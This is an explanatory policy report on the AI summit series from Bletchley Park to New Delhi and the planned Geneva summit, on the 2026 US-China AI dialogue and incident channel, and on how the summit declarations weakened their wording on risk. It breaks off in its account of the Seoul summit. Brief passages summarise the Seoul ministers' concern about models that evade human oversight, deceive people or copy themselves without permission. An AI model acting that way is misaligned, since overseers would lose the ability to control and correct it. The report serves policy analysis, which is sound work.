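# The international AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi and the US-China channel on AI safety

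## The AI summits and the US-China channel: what each one is

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, in England. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva in June 2027, followed by one in the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The United States and China both attended the Bletchley Park summit. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls them the world's two leading AI powers in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

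In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to their own dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to an incident channel, through which either government can tell the other about an AI incident. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements and explains that Washington's name reflects the preference of President Trump, who dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead.

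The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), now have two settings in which to discuss it. The new channel might be an offshoot of the summits, unrelated to them, or separate but still sharing information with them. To tell which, we need to know how each arrangement works, and the summits are more loosely organized than their name suggests.

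### The summits, past and planned

| Dates | Host | Official name | Main text | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | South Korea |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration | France |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Summit statement | India |
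| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | Switzerland |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | – | United Arab Emirates |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – |

The dates for Seoul and Paris come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The report listed the New Delhi summit for 19–20 February, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that lobbies on AI risk, gives the dates as 16–20 February.

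After the first summit, the word "safety" was dropped from the title and the agenda broadened. The Seoul summit covered other topics besides safety, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* finds some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley Park unusual. The summit in France went further, with separate tracks on topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit two priorities, which are to seize the opportunities of AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. The government says it kept the framework open enough to take in new developments.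 This flexibility may prove useful, since the office published the plan on 14 August 2026, about six weeks before Washington and Beijing announced their agreement.

Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). The phrase could mean a secretariat, a fixed calendar, a standing group of countries, or just better-run meetings.

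The Geneva summit will run back to back with the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit, NDTV reported. AI for Good has presented practical uses of AI, such as in health care and disaster response, every year since 2017. The ITU and its UN partners run it, and it is not part of the summit series, although Switzerland co-hosts it.

In the months before June 2027, a programme of preparatory events, the "Road to Geneva", is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. One of them, a conference near Lausanne in November 2026, illustrates how the US-China question looks from a smaller country. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, which announces the conference, starts from the premise that AI capability is concentrating in the United States and China, and that middle powers increasingly depend on models and decisions they do not control.

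### How the series works

The summit series has no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. The fullest account of how it works is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo by thirty authors that draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. The memo advocates a lasting series focused on advanced AI, so its description of how the summits work is more reliable than its recommendations.

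The AI summits began without an institution to run them, and nobody has built one yet. No founding document sets out who belongs, who picks the next host or who checks whether promises are kept. International meetings are usually set up by a treaty that creates an organisation, whose secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the yearly UN climate conferences.

The ITU wrote in 2025 that the summits had moved from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) disagree in part in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*. They found in July 2026 that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and they think this limits its effect on policy. The ITU is right that the meetings recur, and hosts are now in place up to 2028. On structure, the 2026 update is the better source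 because it is later and entirely about this question.

Switzerland's selection for 2027 shows how a country becomes host. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting at the latter, according to the Swiss Federal Council in June 2025. In a press release of 28 January 2026, *AI Summit 2027*, the Council confirmed the offer and said that Switzerland had prepared in close collaboration with India, that the funding was secure, and that a final decision would come at the Delhi summit. There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit at the leaders' plenary. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then confirmed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

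Several people have proposed a more orderly way to choose hosts. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, called for a more transparent method and suggested that the host should perhaps be a country with companies at the AI frontier, while conceding that this would rule out most countries. The 2025 memo instead favours neutral venues, because these make it easier for the major AI powers to attend. It proposed that a core group of leading AI countries should bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, with hosting rotating between regions. It also called for past, present and future hosts to work together as a "troika". Some of this has happened without a formal rule, since the series had its 2028 host two years ahead and the Emirates will work with Switzerland as a partner on the Geneva summit. But Switzerland is not on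 the memo's provisional list of core countries, so it could not have bid under that scheme.

The host decides the guest list and the agenda. For Bletchley Park, the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union. Ministers from all 28 participants met on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of leaders chosen by the host met and agreed a further statement on safety testing. Seoul kept the same 28 participants and the same format, while France planned for more than 90 countries. The British list included every host since (South Korea, France and India) and the hosts chosen for future summits (Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates).

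Swiss preparations illustrate how a host controls a summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work, together with the foreign and economic departments. The government puts the cost at nearly 6 million francs. Sponsors may contribute but may not influence the strategic direction, official agenda or political results.

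The summits produce declarations, which are political promises endorsed by ministers or leaders. They are not legally binding, because states do not formally consent to be bound by them as they do with a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* likewise describes the initiatives that governments and companies announced in New Delhi as voluntary and non-binding. The summits also have no secretariat, so nobody has the job of tracking the promises. Any pressure to keep them comes from the schedule of summits. At Seoul, for instance, governments got AI companies to promise to present their frameworks for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris.

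This looseness is less clearly a fault than the calls for reform suggest. Even the 2025 memo credits the informal format with winning over heads of government, who could shape a summit to their own priorities and so had reason to back it. A strict rulebook might have kept some of them away. But topics shift from year to year, records get lost, and unfinished work can lapse when a new host has other interests. To add continuity while keeping the flexibility, the memo proposes two tracks. A core group, potentially including both the United States and China, would work steadily on advanced AI, and each host would run a wider programme beside it. No host has yet adopted the plan, and the 2026 update still argues for it. The memo also says that the real difficulty is political will, which no design will supply. That seems right, and it applies equally to a two-country channel.

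### Institutes, dialogues and alert lines

Governments do part of their work on AI risk between summits, through AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Their staff might give a model a series of hacking tasks to find out how much it would help an attacker. This work requires technical experts, computing power and access to models that mostly belong to private companies.

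Countries differ considerably in the institutions they have built for AI safety. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the yearly budget of the American body, a part of the Commerce Department now called CAISSI, at 15 million dollars. The British institute has nearly 90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford's AI Index, which the article cites. China has no single specialised body. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others share responsibility. Many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models.

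The institutes' international network grew out of the Seoul summit. When Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote, its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's AI Office. China was not a member. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argued for aligning the summits' agenda closely with the institutes' work. But Velasco is also the lead author of the 2025 memo, which warns that China may feel excluded and engage less if the summits rely heavily on the network.

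A diplomatic dialogue is a series of scheduled talks that lasts only as long as both sides keep agreeing on the next date. Each side names a delegation, and the two agree on a subject. The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November. They met again only after Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start afresh. Xiao points out that the two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI while the technology advanced very quickly.

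An incident channel, unlike a dialogue, has no schedule, and ideally it goes unused for long stretches. When something goes wrong, one government uses it to warn the other quickly enough for the warning to be useful. Someone must be there to receive the message, and both sides need roughly the same idea of what counts as an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent distinguished the dialogue from the channel in a speech in New York in November 2026, which UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* summarises from The Hindu. He expects the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The direct channel is for notifying each other of serious incidents.

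Each probably needs the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. An official who receives an alarming message from a stranger has little to judge it by. Regular talks are one way for officials on both sides to get to know each other and agree in advance what a warning should contain.

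### Four tests for inside, outside and linked

A bilateral channel is any standing contact between the US and Chinese governments on AI risk. It is *inside* the summit series if the series created it or if it answers to the series, and *outside* otherwise. An outside channel is *linked* if it exchanges texts, staff or findings with the summits. Meeting in the same city or week does not establish a connection. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in 2024, and the 2027 summit will take place there. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance also met there in the summer of 2026, bringing together all 193 member states, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes. The summits created neither the 2024 talks nor the Dialogue. Four tests give better evidence of how a channel relates to the summits.

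One test of whether a body belongs to the summit series is who gave it its mandate, meaning the decision that created it and set its task. The scientific report on the safety of advanced AI belongs to the series because governments commissioned it through the summits, while the UN's Global Dialogue is outside it because its authority comes from the UN. The evidence for a mandate is a text or a decision by someone entitled to make it, together with any duty to report back, and a polite reference to earlier summits in a communiqué would not be enough.

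The host of each summit decides whom to invite, and the number has ranged from 28 participants to plans for more than 90 countries. A channel between two governments is closed to others by design, but it could still include them in limited ways. For example, a third government might attend as an observer, or a summit host might receive a briefing.

**Which ministries run it?** If the same officials prepare a country's position for the summits and for its bilateral talks, they can carry ideas from one to the other without any formal arrangement. Who attends also affects what the talks can achieve. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. That contrast may be slightly overstated. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson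 Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator alongside its foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. Both accounts may be true, since a technical ministry can send a diplomat. A list of ministries is therefore weak evidence, which can support a conclusion based on the other tests but is not enough on its own.

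The US-China channel is linked to the summits if information flows between them. Otherwise it is merely outside them. For example, the two governments might work out a testing method together and then share it with other countries' institutes, or a summary of incidents might reach the next summit. The two governments might also adopt definitions from a summit text. A published text, a named official who serves in both settings or a shared set of test results would establish a link, but a lack of public evidence would not rule one out, because some of this could happen in private.

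## What the four summits' texts say

The four summits produced six main texts. Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi account for one each, and Seoul for three: a declaration by leaders, an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers the next day. These texts are the best record of what governments have agreed about AI risk through the summits, and of whether those governments ever asked for anything like a US-China channel.

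The wording of these texts shows what governments were willing to endorse. Governments take some care over it even when it has no legal force. Before the Paris summit, for example, the European Union ran a formal approval procedure for the statement, even though the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). But the wording doesn't show what a government privately intended or whether it later did what it had promised. It is also an incomplete record of the meeting. France gave its summit five workstreams, including one on trust, safety and security, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), but the Paris statement has one short paragraph on that subject.

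### Warnings about severe risk

The governments at Bletchley Park were most concerned about frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says it could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase means that a model might do something its makers never wanted, and they might struggle to stop it. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation.

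Besides catastrophic risks, the governments listed bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and deceptive content in the declaration, and called all of these critically important. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which matters for the later dispute about when the summits changed direction.

The word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the five later texts. In Seoul the ministers used the milder word "severe", but they were much more specific about what the risks were. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model with the ability or the tendency to "evade human oversight", for example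 by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

Descriptions like these are useful because researchers can test for what they describe, but no one can test for catastrophic harm in general. For example, a laboratory can ask a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen, or check whether it copies its own files to another computer after being told not to.

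The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds, the levels at which the risk from a model would be severe without precautions. They planned to work on these with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is the most specific task in the six texts.

Their leaders were vaguer in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and referred to a "broad range of risks" without naming any. The ministers' text from the following day suggests that Seoul did not water down the Bletchley warnings, although the leaders' text alone gives that impression.

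The deadline passed, and the Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains nothing about thresholds, weapons or loss of control. The word "risks" occurs once, where the participants promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning AI's effect on whether people can trust what they read and see. They praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but do not take up the work the Seoul ministers had left unfinished.

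In New Delhi the participants went further still. The AI Impact Summit Declaration (2026) contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", whereas "risk" or "risks" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration. The nearest thing to a warning is a clause under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". It closely resembles a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, though the drafters may not have had that sentence in front of them. At Bletchley Park the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi clause has "security aspects" where the Bletchley sentence has "risks", and "important" where it has "especially urgent", and it doesn't mention actions to address the risks.

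News reports overstated the concern about safety in the New Delhi declaration. An AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), described a cautious tone on safety risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or pathogens.

Last-minute bargaining in Delhi does not explain the softness either. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, so if anyone removed stronger language, they did it before the delegations arrived. India delayed the release by a day, but its government told reporters this was to collect more signatures.

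### How firm the promises were

The Bletchley governments resolved to work together on AI risks, intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, support an international network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue. These aims were rather loose. On regulation, each country would build its own risk-based policies, which could differ from those of other countries. The governments said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

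In Seoul the ministers mostly wrote about what they "recognized" and "planned". They recognized their growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks, and planned to share test data and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. On thresholds, they likewise only hoped to have proposals. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported this as a commitment to develop shared limits, which is stronger than the ministers' own words. They used "threshold" to mean a point at which precautions become necessary, and did not agree that anyone would have to stop there.

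Much of the Paris statement reads more like a report on the summit than a list of next steps. Participants "have launched" a platform for public-interest AI and "have discussed" energy. The statement names some events at which countries could follow up, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but not the next summit in the series, even though India, which would host it, was co-chairing the Paris one. The Bletchley and Seoul texts had both ended by mentioning the next summit. Its omission from the Paris statement weakened the main pressure on governments to keep their promises.

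The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "take note of" six times and the word "voluntary" ten times. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted on 7 September 2001, describes both terms as neutral, "neither approval nor disapproval". The AI summits are not UN meetings, so the definition does not bind them, but governments that deal with UN resolutions every year almost certainly knew of it.

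Press coverage overstated the text here, too. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, the declaration calls for the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI systems trustworthy. The participants only recognized that the Commons was being developed.

### Eight subjects compared

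The table puts the three Seoul texts in one column. "Nothing" means the subject is absent from the text, though delegates may have discussed it.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | "Catastrophic" harm possible; cyber and biotechnology the main worries | Severe risk from help with chemical or biological weapons | Nothing | Nothing beyond "security aspects" |
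| Loss of human control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Safety testing by developers; no mention of release | Outside evaluations and joint guidelines; no promise to test before release | Nothing on safety tests; support for audits of public-interest AI | Shared benchmarks and tools |
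| Incident reporting | Nothing | "Monitoring" of incidents as a possible joint step | Nothing | Nothing |
| Development and access | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Fair sharing of benefits; training; a voice for developing countries | First of six priorities; public-interest AI platform | Leading theme; voluntary charter on access |
| Energy | Clean energy as a use for AI | Developers to consider the energy they consume | Observatory with the International Energy Agency | Efficient systems; voluntary principles and a playbook |
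| Jobs | Employment as a field that already uses AI | Retraining | Network of observatories | Voluntary principles on reskilling |
| Military use | Nothing | Nothing explicit | Civil uses only | Nothing |

The row on testing has fewer entries than the early summits' reputation would suggest, because neither the Bletchley Declaration nor any of the Seoul texts contains a promise by governments to test models before companies release them. At Bletchley Park, testing was mainly addressed at the smaller leaders' meeting, where ten countries and the EU, along with AI companies, recognized the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement separate from the declaration. China was not in that group, so it was not a party to the first summit's main text on testing before release, a subject Bessent expects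 the US-China dialogue to cover.

The later texts cover energy and jobs in more detail than the earlier ones. The Paris participants claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". This slightly overstates the novelty, since the Seoul ministers had already asked developers to consider their energy use and had recommended low-power chips. The new element in Paris was a body to collect figures on energy use. The Seoul text mentioned retraining only briefly, while the Paris text set out a plan for observatories to study how AI changes work, with attention to working conditions and to talks between employers and employees. In New Delhi the emphasis returned to skills. The participants there also presented energy efficiency partly as a way to make AI affordable. A country short of electricity and computing power has good reason to share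 that aim.

None of the texts deals with military AI. A note in the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such sentence, but in Seoul the ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Read strictly, that phrase would exclude both military systems and any model that a company keeps for itself. Despite the note in their statement, the Paris participants also listed humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among matters for global reflection. Whatever they meant by this, the texts give the United States and China no agreed rules for an AI incident that involves their armed forces.

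### Did the summits turn from safety to opportunity?

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, shares the common view that there has been a global move from safety towards action, opportunity and faster innovation. According to the study, the Seoul summit foreshadowed the change by putting innovation on the agenda, and the Paris summit completed it. Its best-known example is the statement by the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety.

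The texts only partly fit this account. The Bletchley Declaration already mentioned innovation, and the ministers in Seoul wrote the most precise description of severe risk of the series. Through Seoul, governments were adding topics while becoming more exact about danger. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls Bletchley Park the start of an "iterative process of consensus-building", which seems fair for the first two summits. Paris broke with that process. Its statement came nine months after Seoul's detailed plan for thresholds and does not mention them.

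The shift away from safety in Paris is better described as a turn towards development and the public interest than towards "economic opportunity". The first of the summit's six priorities was to make AI accessible and so reduce digital divides. Others covered the environment, the future of work and international governance. The priority on innovation came with a warning against market concentration in a few companies. Vance had come to promote a different programme, and the United States refused to sign, as did the United Kingdom, according to Business Standard.

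The description suits New Delhi better, though still imperfectly. The declaration's seven themes include economic growth and access to AI resources. But the participants also endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation", and this time the United States signed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American signature showed that the agenda had the industry's approval and did little to protect the public.

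The stated purpose of safety also changed, though less visibly. The Bletchley governments wanted safety mainly to prevent harm. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) called it "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". British and French ministers, introducing the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shortly before the Paris summit, promised "no adoption of this technology without safety" and added that safety brings trust. The New Delhi text called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" to building trust and maximizing benefits.

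It is reasonable for governments to value safety because it helps adoption, since people are slow to use products they distrust. But this gives governments a weaker motive to worry about rare disasters, because customers may trust a model for years before anything goes badly wrong with it. Such governments will tend to look first at faults that users notice.

### The quarrel over Paris

Critics objected to the Paris statement before anyone had signed it. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of 30 January 2025 and collected reactions from people working on AI policy. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI safety institute, found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Transformer itself complained that the French had built on none of the earlier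 commitments and, in particular, had dropped the thresholds. The criticism applies equally to the final statement, whose paragraph on trust and safety is identical to the draft's.

One of these experts, Nick Moës of the think tank The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform promising, but also asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

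The hosts hold that wider access is itself an aim of AI governance. A country without computing power, trained staff or data in its own languages must use AI on terms that others set, and it has little means of checking a model for itself. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, Anne Bouverot, who led the French summit, had earlier proposed a fund of 500 million euros for public-interest AI, a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. India made a similar case a year later. According to the Financial Express article *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*, the core idea of the New Delhi declaration was that AI must not deepen existing divides. The article also quoted the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who insisted that safety and trust were "at the centre".

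The hosts have a good case on access. The Bletchley governments had also wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity, and a summit series that ignored most of the world's population would hardly have been global. But this does not explain why the work on thresholds had to stop. The Seoul ministers had covered chemical weapons, deceptive models, low-power chips and digital literacy in one statement, so there was room for both subjects. Transformer reports that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". If that is right, the omission in Paris looks like a choice. Vaishnaw's claim is even harder to reconcile with a declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

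The growing number of countries may have played some part, since precise wording is harder to agree on in a larger group. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while AFP counted 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But the number of countries cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and China, the two one would expect to have the most trouble agreeing, both endorsed the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

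Access gained less in the texts than safety lost. New Delhi's main instrument for access, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is "voluntary and non-binding", and the participants only took note of it. The Paris statement had also left out Bouverot's binding standards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive about New Delhi and told AFP that the important thing was to have any commitments at all. He wanted countries to develop them into binding law, which would be easier if the texts contained more to build on.

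### Incidents, alerts and talks between two governments

None of the six texts mentions talks between the United States and China, a crisis hotline, or a duty for one state to warn another. Two passages come close. At Bletchley Park, the governments wanted their research network to complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". This covers cooperation between two countries, but the sentence is about safety research. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders said their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents".

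Monitoring incidents is much slower than sending a warning through an incident channel. Researchers gather cases, often long afterwards, and look for patterns. The signatories in Seoul were also ten countries and the EU, without China, so even read generously, the phrase is not a mandate for a US-China channel.

The Seoul summit took place a week after the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva. The leaders' declaration named other forums where governments were working on AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe. This was an obvious place to acknowledge the US-China channel, but the leaders left out the Geneva talks. That may be because China did not sign the declaration, and it would have been awkward to comment on the talks when only one of the two parties was signing.

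The United States and India also signed a bilateral declaration on AI at the New Delhi summit, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The summit declaration does not mention it.

Language about alerts did appear in a short text signed outside the summit series. President Macron convened governments and companies in Paris on 9 November 2026, and nine governments and nine companies signed it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same document under different names. It returns to loss of control, dangerous misuse and independent evaluation. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, including between governments.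 The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

Some of the verbs in the Paris Call are stronger than those in the New Delhi text, but on alerts between states the signatories went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked teeth. From the four summits, the signatories credit only the company commitments made in Seoul. They do not mention the channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed on some six weeks earlier, and neither government signed the Call.

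The summit texts therefore offer American and Chinese officials little they could use to define a serious AI incident. The most useful wording comes from the Seoul ministers and covers models that help with weapons or evade human oversight, but China did not agree to it. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations, but the first has a general warning about misuse and control, and the only relevant wording in the second is the phrase "security aspects".

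## How the United States and China took part in each summit

The United States has endorsed five of the six main summit texts, and China has endorsed three. The only two that both countries have endorsed are the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Safety testing statement, November 2023 (side text) | Among the named participants | Not among the named participants |
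| Seoul Declaration, leaders, May 2024 | Endorsed | Not in the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders, May 2024 | Endorsed | Not in the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Joined the talks, did not endorse |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The totals exclude the side text on safety testing. A government may not have endorsed a text because it declined to, or because the host never asked it to.

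### The row over China's invitation

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited China to Bletchley Park against the wishes of some of his own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, describes a great deal of controversy over the decision and advises a "delicate approach" to China.

The most prominent critic was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued in the letter that China had used technology to help oppress millions, and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" (Asian Lite, 2023). Other British lawmakers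 asked whether a country the West regards as a technological rival and a military threat should be in meetings about sensitive technology.

Sunak had defended the invitation a few hours before Truss intervened. He said that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China might not have been easy but was right. The Independent reported that he also admitted some doubt about whether the Chinese would come, even though they had accepted.

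Truss's point about compliance mattered little for the Bletchley Declaration, which is not binding and contains hardly anything that a government could break. It would matter more for an agreement under which one country relied on another's word. The worry about sensitive technology was stronger, and the British government seems to have accepted it. Asian Lite reported before the summit that Chinese officials could attend both days, but not a second-day meeting on the safety and security risks of AI.

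After China endorsed the declaration, Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. The endorsement refutes the second group, but it doesn't settle the argument with the first, since Truss had claimed that China's signature would be worthless.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. The United States sent more senior officials: Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, on the first day and Vice-President Kamala Harris on the second. A photograph in BusinessLIVE (2023) shows Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, listening to Wu speak. Britain published the declaration on the first day, and both countries supported it.

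Wu told the summit that Beijing was ready to collaborate more and to help build an international "governance framework", according to South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit* reports that he also promoted China's Global Initiative on AI Governance, and that China wants equal emphasis on development and security. This helps explain why China readily endorsed some of the later texts.

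China's role on the second day is less clear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" senior representatives. Wu was not on the British list or in the group photograph, but the next day his ministry said he had attended, according to a Reuters story published by Kontan, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). The British government declined to comment on individual countries.

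The ministry had an interest in saying that Britain had not shut China out. But Britain did not deny the claim, and the invitation covered both days, so Wu probably attended at least part of the second day's meetings. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an academic commentary from the University of Southampton, accepts that he attended the closed-door leaders' meetings and calls his presence notable but necessary, given China's influence on AI.

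Reuters offered several reasons why Britain might have kept quiet. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions where like-minded countries worked together. Britain may also have wanted to show a united front, as China did not back the meeting's agreement on testing AI models. Or the reason may have been protocol, because Wu was junior to the others.

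The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and it is unclear whether Britain had offered it the chance. According to the UK government's record of the statement, the participating governments planned to share test results where they could do so safely, second staff to one another and work with governments that had "aligned interests". Some of the tests would cover national security, and attackers could use a result showing how far a model helps them. That may be why the hosts preferred a smaller group, since a government would want to trust whoever received such results. The ten companies that took part, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, were all Western too.

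China could therefore join in a general warning about AI, but not in an arrangement for exchanging findings about particular models.

### Seoul: in the talks but not on the statement

The hosts in Seoul again split the summit into a small meeting of leaders and a larger one of ministers. The leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and Harris again represented the United States, according to The Washington Times (2024). China was absent. The South Korean president's office had said beforehand that China did not plan to join the leaders' meeting but would send a representative to the in-person meeting the next day, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

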